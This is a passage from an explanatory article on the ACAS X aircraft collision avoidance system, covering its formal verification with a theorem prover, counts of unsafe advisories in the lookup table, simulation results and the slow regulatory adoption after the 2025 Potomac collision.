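Other parts of the system do exclude advisories. If one aircraft has chosen to climb, its computer instructs the other aircraft's computer not to select a climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues planned to keep this TCAS mechanism in the version for large airliners, ACAS Xa. Close to the ground, both TCAS and ACAS Xa give traffic alerts but no instructions to manoeuvre.

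That ban mattered in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington and 67 people died. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA's programme manager, Neal Suchy, told investigators that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have issued an instruction to avoid the collision. In a simulation, ACAS Xr, a prototype for helicopters, gave the helicopter's crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board has since asked for a study of whether ACAS Xa can safely issue instructions at lower altitudes.

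Adding costs or bans only in flight has the same weakness as blocking forbidden actions when the planner reads off its policy. Waiting may score best in the table because of a later descent that the ground would prevent. Including height above the ground in the MDP would fix this, but another variable with ten values would make the main table ten times as large.

### Comparing the table with a proof

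Jeannin and colleagues worked with the developers to find where the table gives unsafe advice. They call an advisory safe in a given state if obeying it forever can't lead to a near mid-air collision. They assume that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and direction, that the aircraft with ACAS X doesn't turn, and that its pilot accelerates towards the required vertical speed at a quarter of g or more.

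They turned this definition into formulas for the region in which each advisory is safe. They then used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that an aircraft that starts in such a region and receives only safe advisories never has a near mid-air collision. The proof covers continuous motion, so it doesn't depend on a grid.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who reacts at once needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft are still more than 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the time needed rises to about 17 seconds in the model's worst case, where the pilot accelerates downwards at a third of g before responding.

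They then compared these regions with the advisories in run 13 of ACAS Xa, the current version at the time. The 2015 paper reports that, with a three-second delay, 15.2 billion of 648.6 billion points (2.3 per cent) had an advisory that was not provably safe even though a safe one existed. The other 97.7 per cent include states in which no advisory passed the test, so not all of them were safe.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, separated the two groups and added a more lenient test. An advisory passes this test if a later one can still correct it. Because the system can change its advice every second, this is closer to how it works in flight. With a three-second delay and vertical acceleration of up to a third of g before the pilot complies, the results were:

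| Test | States checked | Table failed, but another advisory passed | No advisory passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever | About 196 billion | 14.95 billion | 11.59 billion |
| Later advisories can still correct it | 648 billion | 278 million | 12.30 billion |

The strict test covered only states in which no advisory was in force yet. Of these, 7.6 per cent failed, a higher share than the 2.3 per cent in the earlier paper. The failure rate on the lenient test was about 0.04 per cent, and the number of failures ranged from 32 million to 899 million, depending on the assumptions about delay and acceleration.

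None of these percentages is the chance of bad advice on a flight, because the grid points lie closer together in dangerous situations and many of the states hardly ever occur. Some failures are also false alarms, because the formulas cover the worst thing the pilot could do. But the check tested only the grid points, so it could have missed unsafe advice between them, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both positions.

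In one failure, our aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 20 seconds from meeting. If both carry on, they cross safely and our aircraft ends up 560 feet above the other. But the table advises "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at a quarter of g, our aircraft gains only about 68 feet while the other loses 500, and they pass 32 feet apart. Unless a later advisory corrects it, this one causes the near collision.

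The 2015 paper attributes a very similar case mainly to inaccurate estimates of the time to closest approach, and reports that the developers were improving that part of the system. The developers had found the same behaviour in their own simulations, and by 2016 they were addressing it in a later revision. They deliberately tolerated some other failures to avoid disturbing pilots before an instruction was necessary. The counts apply only to run 13, which predates the standard that the industry adopted in 2018.

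Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X:

- give advisories outside the safe regions a prohibitive cost when computing the table
- check the final advisory and replace it if it is unsafe
- add the safe regions as another online score

The first is a penalty, and as usual its size is difficult to choose. The second is a shield and has the strongest guarantee, provided the model's assumptions hold. It seems the best choice where a safe advisory exists, but applying it everywhere would bring back many early alerts the designers chose to avoid. The lenient test would be a better basis for a shield, since it blocks an advisory only when later advice might come too late.

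A more serious limit of the proof is that it assumes the other aircraft flies straight, whereas at Überlingen both crews were manoeuvring. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses this problem and criticises earlier analyses for severely restricting what the other aircraft could do.

### Simulated safety and slow adoption

In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X reduced the collision risk by 47 per cent compared with TCAS and issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions without a warning system, about 90 remained with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X. The article also gives the improvement as 54 per cent, which doesn't fit these figures. ACAS X issued 56 per cent fewer advisories for aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically.

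ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, issuing 2,783 more advisories, an increase of over a third. The team had not included such approaches in the MDP, so the planner treated normal landings as possible conflicts. A separate mode, ACAS Xo, is meant to deal with this. The team had also tuned the logic repeatedly on the same four sets of test encounters, so the overall results may look better than they would on new encounters.

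The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. But Maggard (2023) reported in an FAA presentation, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, that no manufacturer had applied for certification under the new standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted ACAS Xa in November 2022, and Europe approved it in March 2025. The section on collision avoidance in the FAA's *Aircraft Wake Turbulence* (2024), updated in September 2025, lists ACAS Xa among the systems permitted in US airspace.

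AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (June 2026) reports that ACAS Xa was approved in Europe but not yet deployed. It quotes a product manager at the equipment maker ACSS who expects the system to enter service between 2035 and 2040. Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, published a month earlier, says that commercial aircraft had been flying with ACAS X for years. The product manager's account is more convincing, because ACSS appears to be the only major avionics company making such equipment and was still waiting to certify the airliner version. The safety figures for ACAS Xa therefore come from tests and simulations, not from airline service.

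The delay is due more to regulation than to value iteration. Only aircraft of completely new design have to carry ACAS Xa, while new aircraft built to an existing design can still use TCAS. Versions for other aircraft may arrive sooner, since ACSS plans to certify one for drones in 2027 and one for helicopters around 2029.

The Potomac collision has increased the pressure on Congress to act. The National Transportation Safety Board wants airlines to fit ACAS X to existing aircraft as well as new ones. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that congressional negotiators agreed in December 2026 to require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on all aircraft that must already broadcast their position. ADS-B In receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and can alert pilots to nearby traffic, but it doesn't instruct them to climb or descend.
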